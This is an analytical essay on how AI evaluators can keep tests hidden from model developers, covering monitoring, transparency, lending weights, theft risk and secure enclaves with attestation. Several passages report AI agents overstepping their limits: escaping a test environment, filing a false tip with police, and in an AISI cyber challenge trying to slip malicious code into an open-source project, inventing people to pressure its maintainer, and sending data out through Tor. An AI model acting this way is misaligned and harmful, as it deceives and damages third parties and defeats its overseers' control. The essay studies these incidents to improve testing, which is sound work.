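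It is less clear that the developer should be the one watching when an outsider runs the test. The OpenAI agents were taking OpenAI's own test, so the company could already see all the traffic, and they got out anyway. Access to the traffic is also of little use if nobody looks at it in time. Anthropic reported further unintended actions in October, during its own evaluations and internal use. In one, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

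External tests can go wrong too, and UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model. But in an external test of an agent, the evaluator usually runs the computers where the agent's commands are carried out, so it sees the same commands as the developer and also their effects. The evaluator can block all connections except those to a short list of approved addresses, which would stop many escapes without anyone reading the test.

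A developer can switch the model off for every account at once, which an evaluator can't do. If it sees traffic from several evaluators, it may also recognise a trick that the same model tried earlier on another evaluator. An evaluator could give the developer most of what it needs for this by reporting any command the model used to try to leave the test environment, without sharing the questions that came before it.

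### Help from the people who built the model

Anthropic made the argument about quality in 2023, after a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had audited one of its models. The team later became METR, and ARC is unrelated to ARC Prize. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior" had it known more about ARC's approach. Anthropic called the approach clever and well designed, and suggested that its technical knowledge of the model would have helped ARC evaluate it more effectively.

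An evaluator's failure to find a dangerous ability is not good evidence that a model lacks it. The evaluator may have given the model an awkward tool, cut its answers off too early or missed a setting that makes it reason for longer. The developer's engineers have probably run into the same problems and might spot the mistake within minutes of seeing a transcript. If nobody catches it and the result helps decide whether to release the model, the developer could release a dangerous model.

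The Fable 5 tests show how much such details can affect a score. When the model's safeguards flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the software recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 could answer the refused questions and 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures.

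An Anthropic engineer watching these tests could have pointed out the switch immediately. But the evaluators only needed a clear label on each answer, which Anthropic could have provided to everyone without reading anyone's questions.

Bucknall and colleagues make a similar reply. They acknowledge that developers often have the most relevant expertise on how to evaluate their own models, but think evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and more information. Evaluators would sometimes have to rediscover things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may well justify this.

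Deeper access can even reduce exposure. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time. An evaluator who can see only the answers has to ask repeatedly to estimate this rate, and even after 40 attempts the estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. If the developer also provides the probability that the model assigns to each option, the evaluator can get the rate by asking once. This works best when the model answers immediately, because if it reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. Developers have some reason to withhold these probabilities, since attackers can use them to infer details of a model's design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could address that risk.

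A developer can also contribute its expertise through software. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation reports some results with a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's features for managing long conversations. The foundation still chooses the tasks. It labels these results and reports them separately from those obtained with its own minimal software, so readers can see how much the developer's features helped.

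Collaboration during a test also risks turning help into coaching. The foundation warns providers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool or expect to keep optimising their models using its feedback. The developer's interests also depend on the type of test. It wants a high score in mathematics, so it has good reason to point out a technical fault that lowered the score. If a high score on a biology test might delay a launch, it has less reason to mention that the evaluator's software was holding the model back. Anthropic's 2023 remark suggests that some developers would speak up anyway, but an evaluator can't count on it.

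Anthropic also made that remark after seeing ARC's final audit report, which contained enough detail for Anthropic to recognise what it could have done better. An evaluator could plan for such feedback by testing in private first, then describing its method to the developer and running a second round with the developer's suggestions. If it used new questions for the second round and published both sets of results, it would benefit from the developer's knowledge without having to trust the developer beforehand.

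### Tests that nobody can inspect

The remaining argument concerns the public as much as the developer. An evaluator can make mistakes or want a particular result, and if its test is secret, outsiders have no good way to tell. Bucknall and colleagues call the case for visible evaluations compelling, though they disagree with its conclusion.

A dispute over Claude Opus 5 shows the problem with private tests. The model did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3 but improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on genre-specific data. Greg Kamradt, a researcher behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the low score might be an isolated lapse, The Decoder reported. Ning later clarified that the model had also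 made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't judge whether the unfamiliar game was a fair test, because they can't play it.

Ordinary mistakes in the answer key are probably a more common problem. If the key is wrong on 5 of a test's 100 questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and one that happens to make the same mistakes as the key can beat it. This hardly mattered when most models scored 40%, but the best ones now score well above 90% on many tests, so errors of this size can decide the ranking.

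The developer is well placed to find such errors, because it can check whether any of its model's answers that were marked wrong were in fact right. But it has little reason to look for errors among the answers marked right. If it reports only the errors that cost it points, its score goes up, but the test doesn't necessarily become more accurate. Someone with no stake in the result would do this better.

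The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) in 2026, that evaluators should maximise transparency by default. At a minimum, they should explain what a test is for and how it works, specify the model and its settings, state the limitations and disclose any conflict of interest. They should also report uncertainty, because a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, may be no worse than one that answers 87.

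The institute wants evaluators to describe their questions in as much detail as is safe, including when they wrote them, because the answers to some questions, such as who is Canada's prime minister, change over time. It also wants them to say whether they used a model to grade the answers and how much people checked its work, since an automated grader can make the same mistake throughout a test.

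The Canadian piece gives little support to developers who want to read the tests, although *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it "a case for maximum transparency". The Canadian institute wants evaluators to withhold questions that contain dangerous information, attack methods that could help criminals, and test sets that developers might train on. It thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk of contamination substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones. It considers impartial third parties well suited to keep the withheld part.

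ISED's piece also distinguishes between audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including a model's vulnerabilities, so they can fix them. A developer can learn that its model gives useful advice on culturing a particular pathogen without getting the 200 questions that revealed this. For dangerous question sets, the institute suggests sharing how the evaluator created and validated the set, with some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples, instead of the questions.

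Descriptions are only useful if evaluators publish them in a form that others can compare. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies a lack of reporting standards as one barrier to transparency in AI, and proposes a standard document to accompany each audit. But a well-written description can still accompany a bad test, because someone has to read the question to find a wrong answer in the key.

Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body could assess evaluators and approve those that meet a certain standard. The body could read a sample of each test's questions. If 20 of a test's 200 questions were flawed and a reviewer read 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one flawed question would be about 89%. The evaluator would have shown a tenth of its test to one outsider, who doesn't train models. Finding a flawed question would justify a full review, but some doubt would remain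 after a clean sample, particularly if the flaws were few or hard to spot. Accreditation also takes time to set up, and they present it as a long-term aim.

Another suggestion is to match openness to sensitivity, keeping tests that involve national security private and being more open about the rest. Evaluators could also publish each test once they have stopped using it. Before first using a test, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the complete file of questions and answers. Once the file was published, anyone could recompute the code to check that the evaluator had not quietly corrected it. Critics would still have to wait, and if a flawed test had already influenced a decision to release a model, the correction would come too late to change that decision. Questions about pathogens may never be safe to publish, so the public would have to rely on whoever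 had been allowed to read them.

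## The case for hosting the model outside the developer's control

The simplest way to hide a test query from a developer is to run the model on someone else's computers. Because the developer never receives the query, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a promise that it won't be logged or that it will be deleted.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) showed in *TRUCE* that this takes few resources with a small model. They loaded a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and a test of 5,153 items onto one cloud machine with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. After they transferred about 25.5 GB, the test needed no further communication, so the host could have disconnected the machine until the scores were ready. At their measured speed of 0.053 seconds per item, the test would take about four and a half minutes.

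The main difficulty in hosting the strongest commercial models outside the developer's control is getting the weights. Possible arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who sees the tests and who can switch the model off. Whoever can switch the model off can stop tests that are dangerous, but can also stop tests they simply don't want run.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights? | Who sees the tests? | Who can switch the model off? |
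|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the evaluator's machines | Anyone who downloads them | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Weights lent to a government or other high-security evaluator | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Neutral host | The developer and the host | The evaluator and the host | The host |
| Separate copy in the developer's data centre, run by an inspector | The developer, with the inspector controlling access to the copy | The evaluator and the inspector | The inspector, or the developer by cutting the power |
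| Cloud reseller | The developer and the cloud company | The evaluator, the cloud company and, for some models, the developer | The cloud company |

### Open weights on the evaluator's machines

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls keeping a test private "trivial" in this case, because the evaluator can run the model on infrastructure it controls. The developer doesn't need to know about the test. It can't swap the model halfway through or withdraw it, and the evaluator can repeat the test on the same weights years later.

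The developer has to trust the evaluator instead. Rajore and colleagues point out that the developer must also trust whoever hosts the model and owns the test to run the evaluation correctly. An evaluator who formats the prompts badly could lower the model's score by several points, and the developer couldn't find the mistake without seeing the test.

Evaluators can't use this method for the most capable closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable of carrying out cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new closed model is safe to release can't wait for an open model to match it.

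*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an AI exam with sealed questions. The organisers would run open-weight models themselves but would test closed ones through an endpoint, a network address that accepts queries. The developer of a closed model could therefore read the questions during the exam, even though they were sealed beforehand.

### Weights lent to a trusted evaluator

A developer could lend its weights to an evaluator with good security, for a fixed period and under a confidentiality agreement. This would hide the queries from the developer and let the evaluator examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say such "white-box" access probably gives the most accurate risk assessments. They also describe interfaces that offer some of the same tools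 without handing over the weights, but if the interface runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator would still have to send its queries there.

The evaluator would need to check that it had received the right model. It could ask both the borrowed copy and the commercial service a few hundred public questions and compare the answers. The developer would see only the public questions. The check would be harder for an unreleased model, because there would be no public version to compare it with.

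Developers have been very reluctant to make such loans. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Many of them work at Google, and they are promoting a different solution, but they are well placed to have heard of a counterexample. They acknowledge that evaluators get direct access to weights for some other high-stakes work, such as studying a model's activations. The people who obtain copies tend to have deep relationships with the developer, and may be its employees.

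Government tests come closer, though the public accounts leave out the most important details. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been trying since April of that year to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It later said that NNSA staff had tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year before the two organisations began developing protections together.

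Confidentiality presumably mattered a great deal here, because a well-informed question about weapon design can itself be secret. But neither account establishes whether the government held the weights or whether anyone at Anthropic could read the prompts. The model might have run on government machines or in a commercial data centre cleared for secret work.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently "provide" it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. It is unclear from the announcement whether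 this means a copy of the weights or only a special account on the developer's servers.

AISI ran the cyber tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026) in its own research environment, where the agents' commands ran on virtual machines separated from the institute's other systems. The models themselves probably ran elsewhere. AISI says that as a trusted testing partner it can disable the developers' misuse classifiers, which sounds more like privileged access to the developers' services than possession of the weights. If so, AISI controlled the agents' environment, but the developers still received the tasks and the output of each command.

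A government institute may not be able to insist on more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Building a secure site in that week would leave no time for the test, so an evaluator would need a permanent site that was ready before the model arrived.

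### A neutral host

A developer that won't trust evaluators with its weights might trust a specialist host. The developer would send the host its model, the evaluator would send its test, and the host would run the test, report the scores, and delete the model and the test. Rajore and colleagues include this arrangement in their open-source testing platform. In the Llama 2 example above, a single machine received both the model and the test.

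One well-guarded site could serve dozens of evaluators, so a developer would need to make only one extra copy of its weights. The host could also check their tests for errors, which would partly address the complaint that nobody can inspect a private test.

But the developer and the evaluator would both have to trust the host completely, because it could read both the model and the test questions. A thief who got in could take several companies' models and a large collection of dangerous questions. The host would also need an income, and if it depended on fees from a few large developers, evaluators would have some reason to doubt its neutrality.

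Machine-learning contests already do roughly this on a small scale when contestants submit a model and the organiser scores it on hidden data. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer sending its weights to an independent host to keep a test secret.

### A separate copy in the developer's data centre

The weights could also stay in the developer's building, on machines that an independent inspector controlled during the test. It might work as follows:

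1. The developer's engineers install the model on a separate group of machines, check it with public questions and leave.
2. The inspector disconnects those machines from the rest of the data centre and controls access to the room.
3. The evaluator loads the private test and runs it. The inspector checks that the files leaving the room contain results and not weights.
4. The inspector wipes the machines, or destroys their drives, before giving them back.

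Running the model on machines the developer has set up avoids moving a huge model to unfamiliar hardware and gives the developer less reason to fear theft. The evaluator has more to worry about, because the developer chose the machines and installed the software. An inspector would need considerable technical skill to find a hidden connection or an unlisted drive. The developer could also cut the power at any moment, though the evaluator would notice.

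Other industries are used to having outsiders on the premises. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site rooms for reviewing documents, escorts for visitors and background checks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies. It models this on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. Those examiners would verify a company's safeguards, but the inspector described here would also have to keep the company away from some of its own machines. No public case of such an arrangement has come to light either.

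### Buying access from a cloud company

Cloud companies already resell some closed models, as Amazon Web Services does through its Bedrock service. An evaluator who tests a model on Bedrock sends the query to Amazon, but for some models Amazon passes the query on to the developer.

AWS's *Data retention* sets out the 2026 terms. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps the data and Anthropic doesn't receive it. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AWS shares the prompts and answers with Anthropic, and they are retained for up to 30 days. Customers must agree to this by choosing the "provider_data_share" setting. Those who choose zero retention get an error instead of an answer.

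Even if the stored copy stays on Amazon's machines, as Anthropic's documentation indicates, the evaluator has still instructed Amazon to share it.

AWS can grant exceptions for particular accounts and models, in coordination with the model's developer. An evaluator that wants to hide its queries from Anthropic would therefore need Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic would learn from the application who was planning to use the model.

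An evaluator can guard against accidentally exposing its test by setting its whole Bedrock account to zero retention, which makes requests to Fable 5 fail. Individual projects can override this setting, so AWS also lets organisations forbid such overrides everywhere. Evaluators who use Opus 4.8 as a substitute when Fable 5 refuses a question can still expose that question. AWS doesn't share the Opus answer with Anthropic, but the evaluator has already sent the question to Fable 5.

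Evaluators can test Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock without revealing their queries to Anthropic, and they don't need a special agreement to do so. They do have to trust Amazon's contract instead of Anthropic's. Amazon is not a fully neutral host, because it builds its own AI models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

### Theft

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft among the main security risks of outside testing. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had Google's support and drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. It describes how, in February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequately restricting access, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

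This case shows that a leak can't be undone, but it is weaker evidence about how safe it would be to lend a model to an evaluator at one guarded site, because Meta had distributed its model to researchers.

The risk of theft depends on how many copies of the weights exist and how long evaluators keep them. Suppose each site holding the weights has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen. If ten evaluators keep permanent copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If each keeps its copy for only two weeks, and the risk is proportional to time, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

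Short loans only help if the evaluator deletes the weights at the end. The developer would have to take this largely on trust, as evaluators do under a zero-data-retention agreement, but the developer has much more at stake. An evaluator can replace a leaked mathematics test for a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. A stolen model without safeguards could help criminals indefinitely, and nobody could monitor how they used it.

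The damage from a theft shrinks as other models catch up. If open models continue to match closed ones on cyberattacks after four to seven months, a theft gives criminals those abilities a few months early. But defenders may need those months to repair their systems, and open models may take longer to catch up in biology or other areas of misuse.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers still faces some risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of queries and trains an imitation on the answers, though the imitation is usually less valuable than the original.

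### Hardware and missing parts

A frontier model needs far more hardware than a 7-billion-parameter one. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their best models, but the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 50 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, and running the model would require additional memory.

Hosting the model outside the developer's control is expensive but not prohibitive. Renting 50 GPUs for a week at $3 per GPU per hour would cost about $25,000, roughly as much as some individual test runs by the ARC Prize Foundation. Buying the GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million. A government institute could afford that more easily than a small nonprofit, which might have to share a neutral host.

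The software is probably a bigger obstacle. Developers write it for their own data centres, sometimes for their own chips, and may consider it almost as secret as the weights. Their engineers would have to adapt it to the host's machines, perhaps in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up safeguards for outside access. They suggest a dedicated liaison and standard procedures to reduce the work.

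The weights are also only part of what customers use. The product may include web search, software that condenses long conversations, and filters that block dangerous requests. In the Fable 5 tests described earlier, the score changed greatly depending on whether another model could answer the questions Fable refused. An evaluator running the weights alone could get very different results from those an ordinary customer would get.

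This is a serious objection to testing safeguards on a borrowed copy. It matters less when the evaluator is measuring what the model can do, because the filters would only get in the way. A developer could lend its classifiers too, but Charnock and colleagues note that sharing them could reveal weaknesses useful to attackers.

An evaluator could ask its dangerous questions on the isolated copy and test the safeguards on the commercial service with less sensitive prompts. It would then have to infer how well the safeguards would handle the dangerous questions.

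### The evaluator's own security

A developer would reasonably ask how well the borrower runs its own systems. AISI's record in 2026 gives some cause for concern, though there is no sign that anyone stole a model.

In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

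AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the permitted task. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

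AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

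These changes would help protect borrowed weights, but they aren't enough. An agent with internet access should never be able to reach the files that contain its own weights. The host could keep those files on separate machines that exchange only text with the agent's environment, and limit how much text can leave. The host would need further precautions against thieves and dishonest employees.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends login credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested. It also warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had learned a similar lesson after assuming that models with alignment training did not need explicit instructions to leave real people alone.

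Other outside test environments have had problems too. Anthropic attributed three of the incidents it disclosed in July to a third party's misconfigured environment. The US radio station WDEZ reported that the company then paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". An evaluator with its own copy of the weights could have kept testing, which would have been useful if its systems were sound but dangerous if they had the same fault.

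Running an agent's model on a developer's servers can also expose information about the evaluator. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Hosting the model on a machine the evaluator controls keeps such discoveries from going to the developer along with the test.

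## The case for secure enclaves that hide both the tests and the model

A developer that lends its weights to an evaluator or a neutral host has to trust someone outside the company not to copy them. A secure enclave could remove most of that risk without exposing the test. The developer would load its weights and the evaluator would load its tests onto one machine, and neither they nor the company that owns the machine could look inside.

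Trask, Messing and colleagues, who used an enclave to test a commercial Google model, start from the risk that a company renting out computers is dishonest. It could read its customers' data, or run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. The researchers argue that with an enclave, the provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to do either. An evaluator who thinks the two companies are unlikely to collude can then use the machine without trusting its owner.

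### How attestation works

Suppose an evaluator wants to send 200 private questions to a model in an enclave on a rented machine. It first needs to know that the enclave is real and what software is running inside. The process goes like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
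2. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The processor destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The layers include the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the test.
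4. The processor signs a report containing these hashes, which is the attestation. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so the evaluator can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave and nowhere else.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends the enclave a random number that has to appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old one.
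6. The evaluator sends its questions only if everything matches.

A common way to record the hashes is to fold each new one into a running value. If Lᵢ is the i-th layer of software, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, the record after each layer is:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ))

Changing a single character in one layer changes the value for that layer and all later ones. AMD's enclaves use SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the company's technology. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same SHA-384 hash as the first.

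A matching hash is only useful if the evaluator knows what software it stands for. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want developers to use reproducible builds, which means publishing the source code and compiling it so that anyone who repeats the process gets exactly the same file. The evaluator, or an auditor they ask, can then read the source, compile it and compute the expected hash. One honest person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substituted program.

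Evaluators can't rebuild the lowest layers, because the chip companies keep that code closed. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what AMD's customers must take on trust, including that the silicon contains no backdoors, that AMD keeps its root keys safe and that the firmware has no exploitable flaws. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider this unavoidable but point out that every customer gets the same closed layers, so a cloud company can't use them to target one evaluator. An evaluator can also refuse machines with firmware older than a certain version.

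Large models run mainly on GPUs, which need their own protection. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, explains that a protected virtual machine on the main processor typically holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU. That virtual machine also configures the GPU. A flaw in the main processor's enclave can therefore expose a test even if the GPU works perfectly.

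### Two users in one enclave

An enclave hides its contents from the machine's owner. But in a model test, the evaluator also wants to hide its questions from the developer, whose code runs inside the enclave and has to read them.

For a simple calculation, the two sides can solve this by agreeing on all the code beforehand. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation, then sends in a balance.

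A model test is harder because the code may be secret too. The developer doesn't want to show the evaluator exactly how its model computes an answer, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. If both keep their code secret, neither can read the whole program, so neither can approve it.

Under the proposed solution, a developer would show the evaluator most of its code and black out the rest, but the hidden parts could call only functions on an agreed list. This is possible because even secret programs consist of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not themselves secret. The list would include basic arithmetic from open-source libraries and exclude anything that can send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

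OpenMined's software PySyft handles the rest of the process. One side rents the enclave, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other special privileges. Both sides check the attestation. They can upload mock versions of the model and the test, so each can write code that works with the other's material. They then upload the real versions and review each other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it, and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

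A list of permitted functions can't stop information from leaking through the results, so the two sides need to limit those too. If the developer receives only a score with 1,000 possible values, hidden code could use it to leak at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), enough for two letters of one question. If the developer received the model's full answers, it could work out most of the questions. The evaluator can safely receive much more than the developer can. A megabyte of answers is only one part in 80,000 of an 80 GB model, so stealing the weights this way would take a very long time.

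The developer could also load the wrong model, perhaps a more cautious version than the public gets, and the enclave would hide the substitution. The evaluator can guard against this by sending the same public questions to the enclave and the commercial service and comparing the answers, as it could with borrowed weights. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest properties of a large model as well as the software around it.

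### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this procedure in its 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the public stand-ins were GPT-2 (an old model that anyone can download) and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset.

Anthropic and the institute each kept their asset on their own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock assets and submitted it, along with rules for how the real ones could be used. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then collected the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

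With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, checking and approving the computation.

That is a lot of work for five rows, but 5,000 wouldn't necessarily take longer, because the participants approve the code rather than each question. An evaluator could also reuse approved code for its next test. The participants had little reason to hesitate, though, because the model and dataset were both public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues planned to judge the procedure partly by how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but they don't report those times. Permission would probably take weeks if the model's weights were proprietary.

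The participants also found that they had to handle too much technical detail. Some wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making users read the certificates. The rehearsal also let the researcher see the model's entire architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would deter most developers.

### The Gemini pilots

Google announced the first tests with real secrets on 27 August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Gemini's weights stay hidden from the evaluator and that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory in Google's cloud, inside an enclave based on Intel's TDX.

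The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons says AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI selected prompts from the reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

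AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers. Its own staff graded the answers, so it didn't need to send its scoring rules to another company's model.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses.

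The technical report on the pilots and the announcements by Google and OpenMined leave out the scores, the number of prompts the evaluators used, and how long the tests took. OpenMined directs readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons. The scores would be of limited interest, since the aim was to try out the method. But the technical report also describes no comparison between the enclave and the ordinary API. Running similar prompts that the evaluators didn't mind exposing through the API would have shown whether the model behaved the same way in the enclave.

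Google calls the model "frontier class", which is an overstatement. Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025) introduced it in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* as the cheapest and fastest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Google would have lost far less from the theft of this model than of its best one. The model had also been generally available for 13 months when the pilots were announced, so they didn't show that the procedure could work under the time pressure of a launch.

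Still, Google put unpublished weights into an enclave alongside another party's code, and MLCommons risked exposing prompts it had kept away from every model. The 2024 rehearsal had involved neither unpublished weights nor secret prompts. OpenMined names security, legal and engineering staff at Google who took part, and their approval may be easier to get the second time.

### Where the pilot fell short of the design

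The technical report openly describes several gaps between the design and the test that AVERI ran.

| Safeguard in the design | What happened with Gemini |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's code, except for hidden parts that use only permitted functions | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to permitted functions |
| Outsiders can rebuild all the software above the chip company's firmware and get the same hashes | Outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of Google's operating system for the enclave |
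| Each side checks the attestation itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report |

The uninspected code is the most serious gap. To make it inspectable, Google's engineers would have had to rebuild the model's software from open-source components, which the team decided was too much work. But the code that runs a model has to handle the prompts in readable form. If it had contained an instruction to save them, AVERI would have depended on the other software in the enclave to stop them from getting out. AVERI knew about this risk and accepted it, which seems reasonable for a pilot, but a government institute whose tests include questions about nerve agents might not accept it.

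The operating system is a smaller worry. Google has published its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without them can compile the source into an identical file. An evaluator can read the source code, but has to trust Google and the outside validators that the running copy matches it.

Relying on Google to verify the attestation is harder to justify, because attestation is meant to spare each side from having to trust the other. In the 2024 rehearsal, Microsoft and Nvidia, which owned neither the model nor the test, did the verification. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues noted that anyone could run such a service. Having someone other than Google run it should therefore be much easier than rewriting the model's software.

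So Google could not see the prompts unless it broke its own safeguards. That is weaker than the announcement's wording, but it improves on an API with zero data retention (ZDR). On an ordinary server, a careless engineer who turns on detailed logging, or a program that saves memory after a crash, can store a test by accident. In an enclave, the memory is encrypted and the operator can't log in, so a leak would usually have to be deliberate. Trask, Messing and colleagues are particularly concerned about accidental leaks, and even the incomplete version should prevent most of them.

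The technical report's 30 authors all belong to organisations that took part, and half of them list Google, an early funder of PySyft, as an affiliation. They deserve credit for describing the gaps, but an independent security team might find others.

### Speed and size

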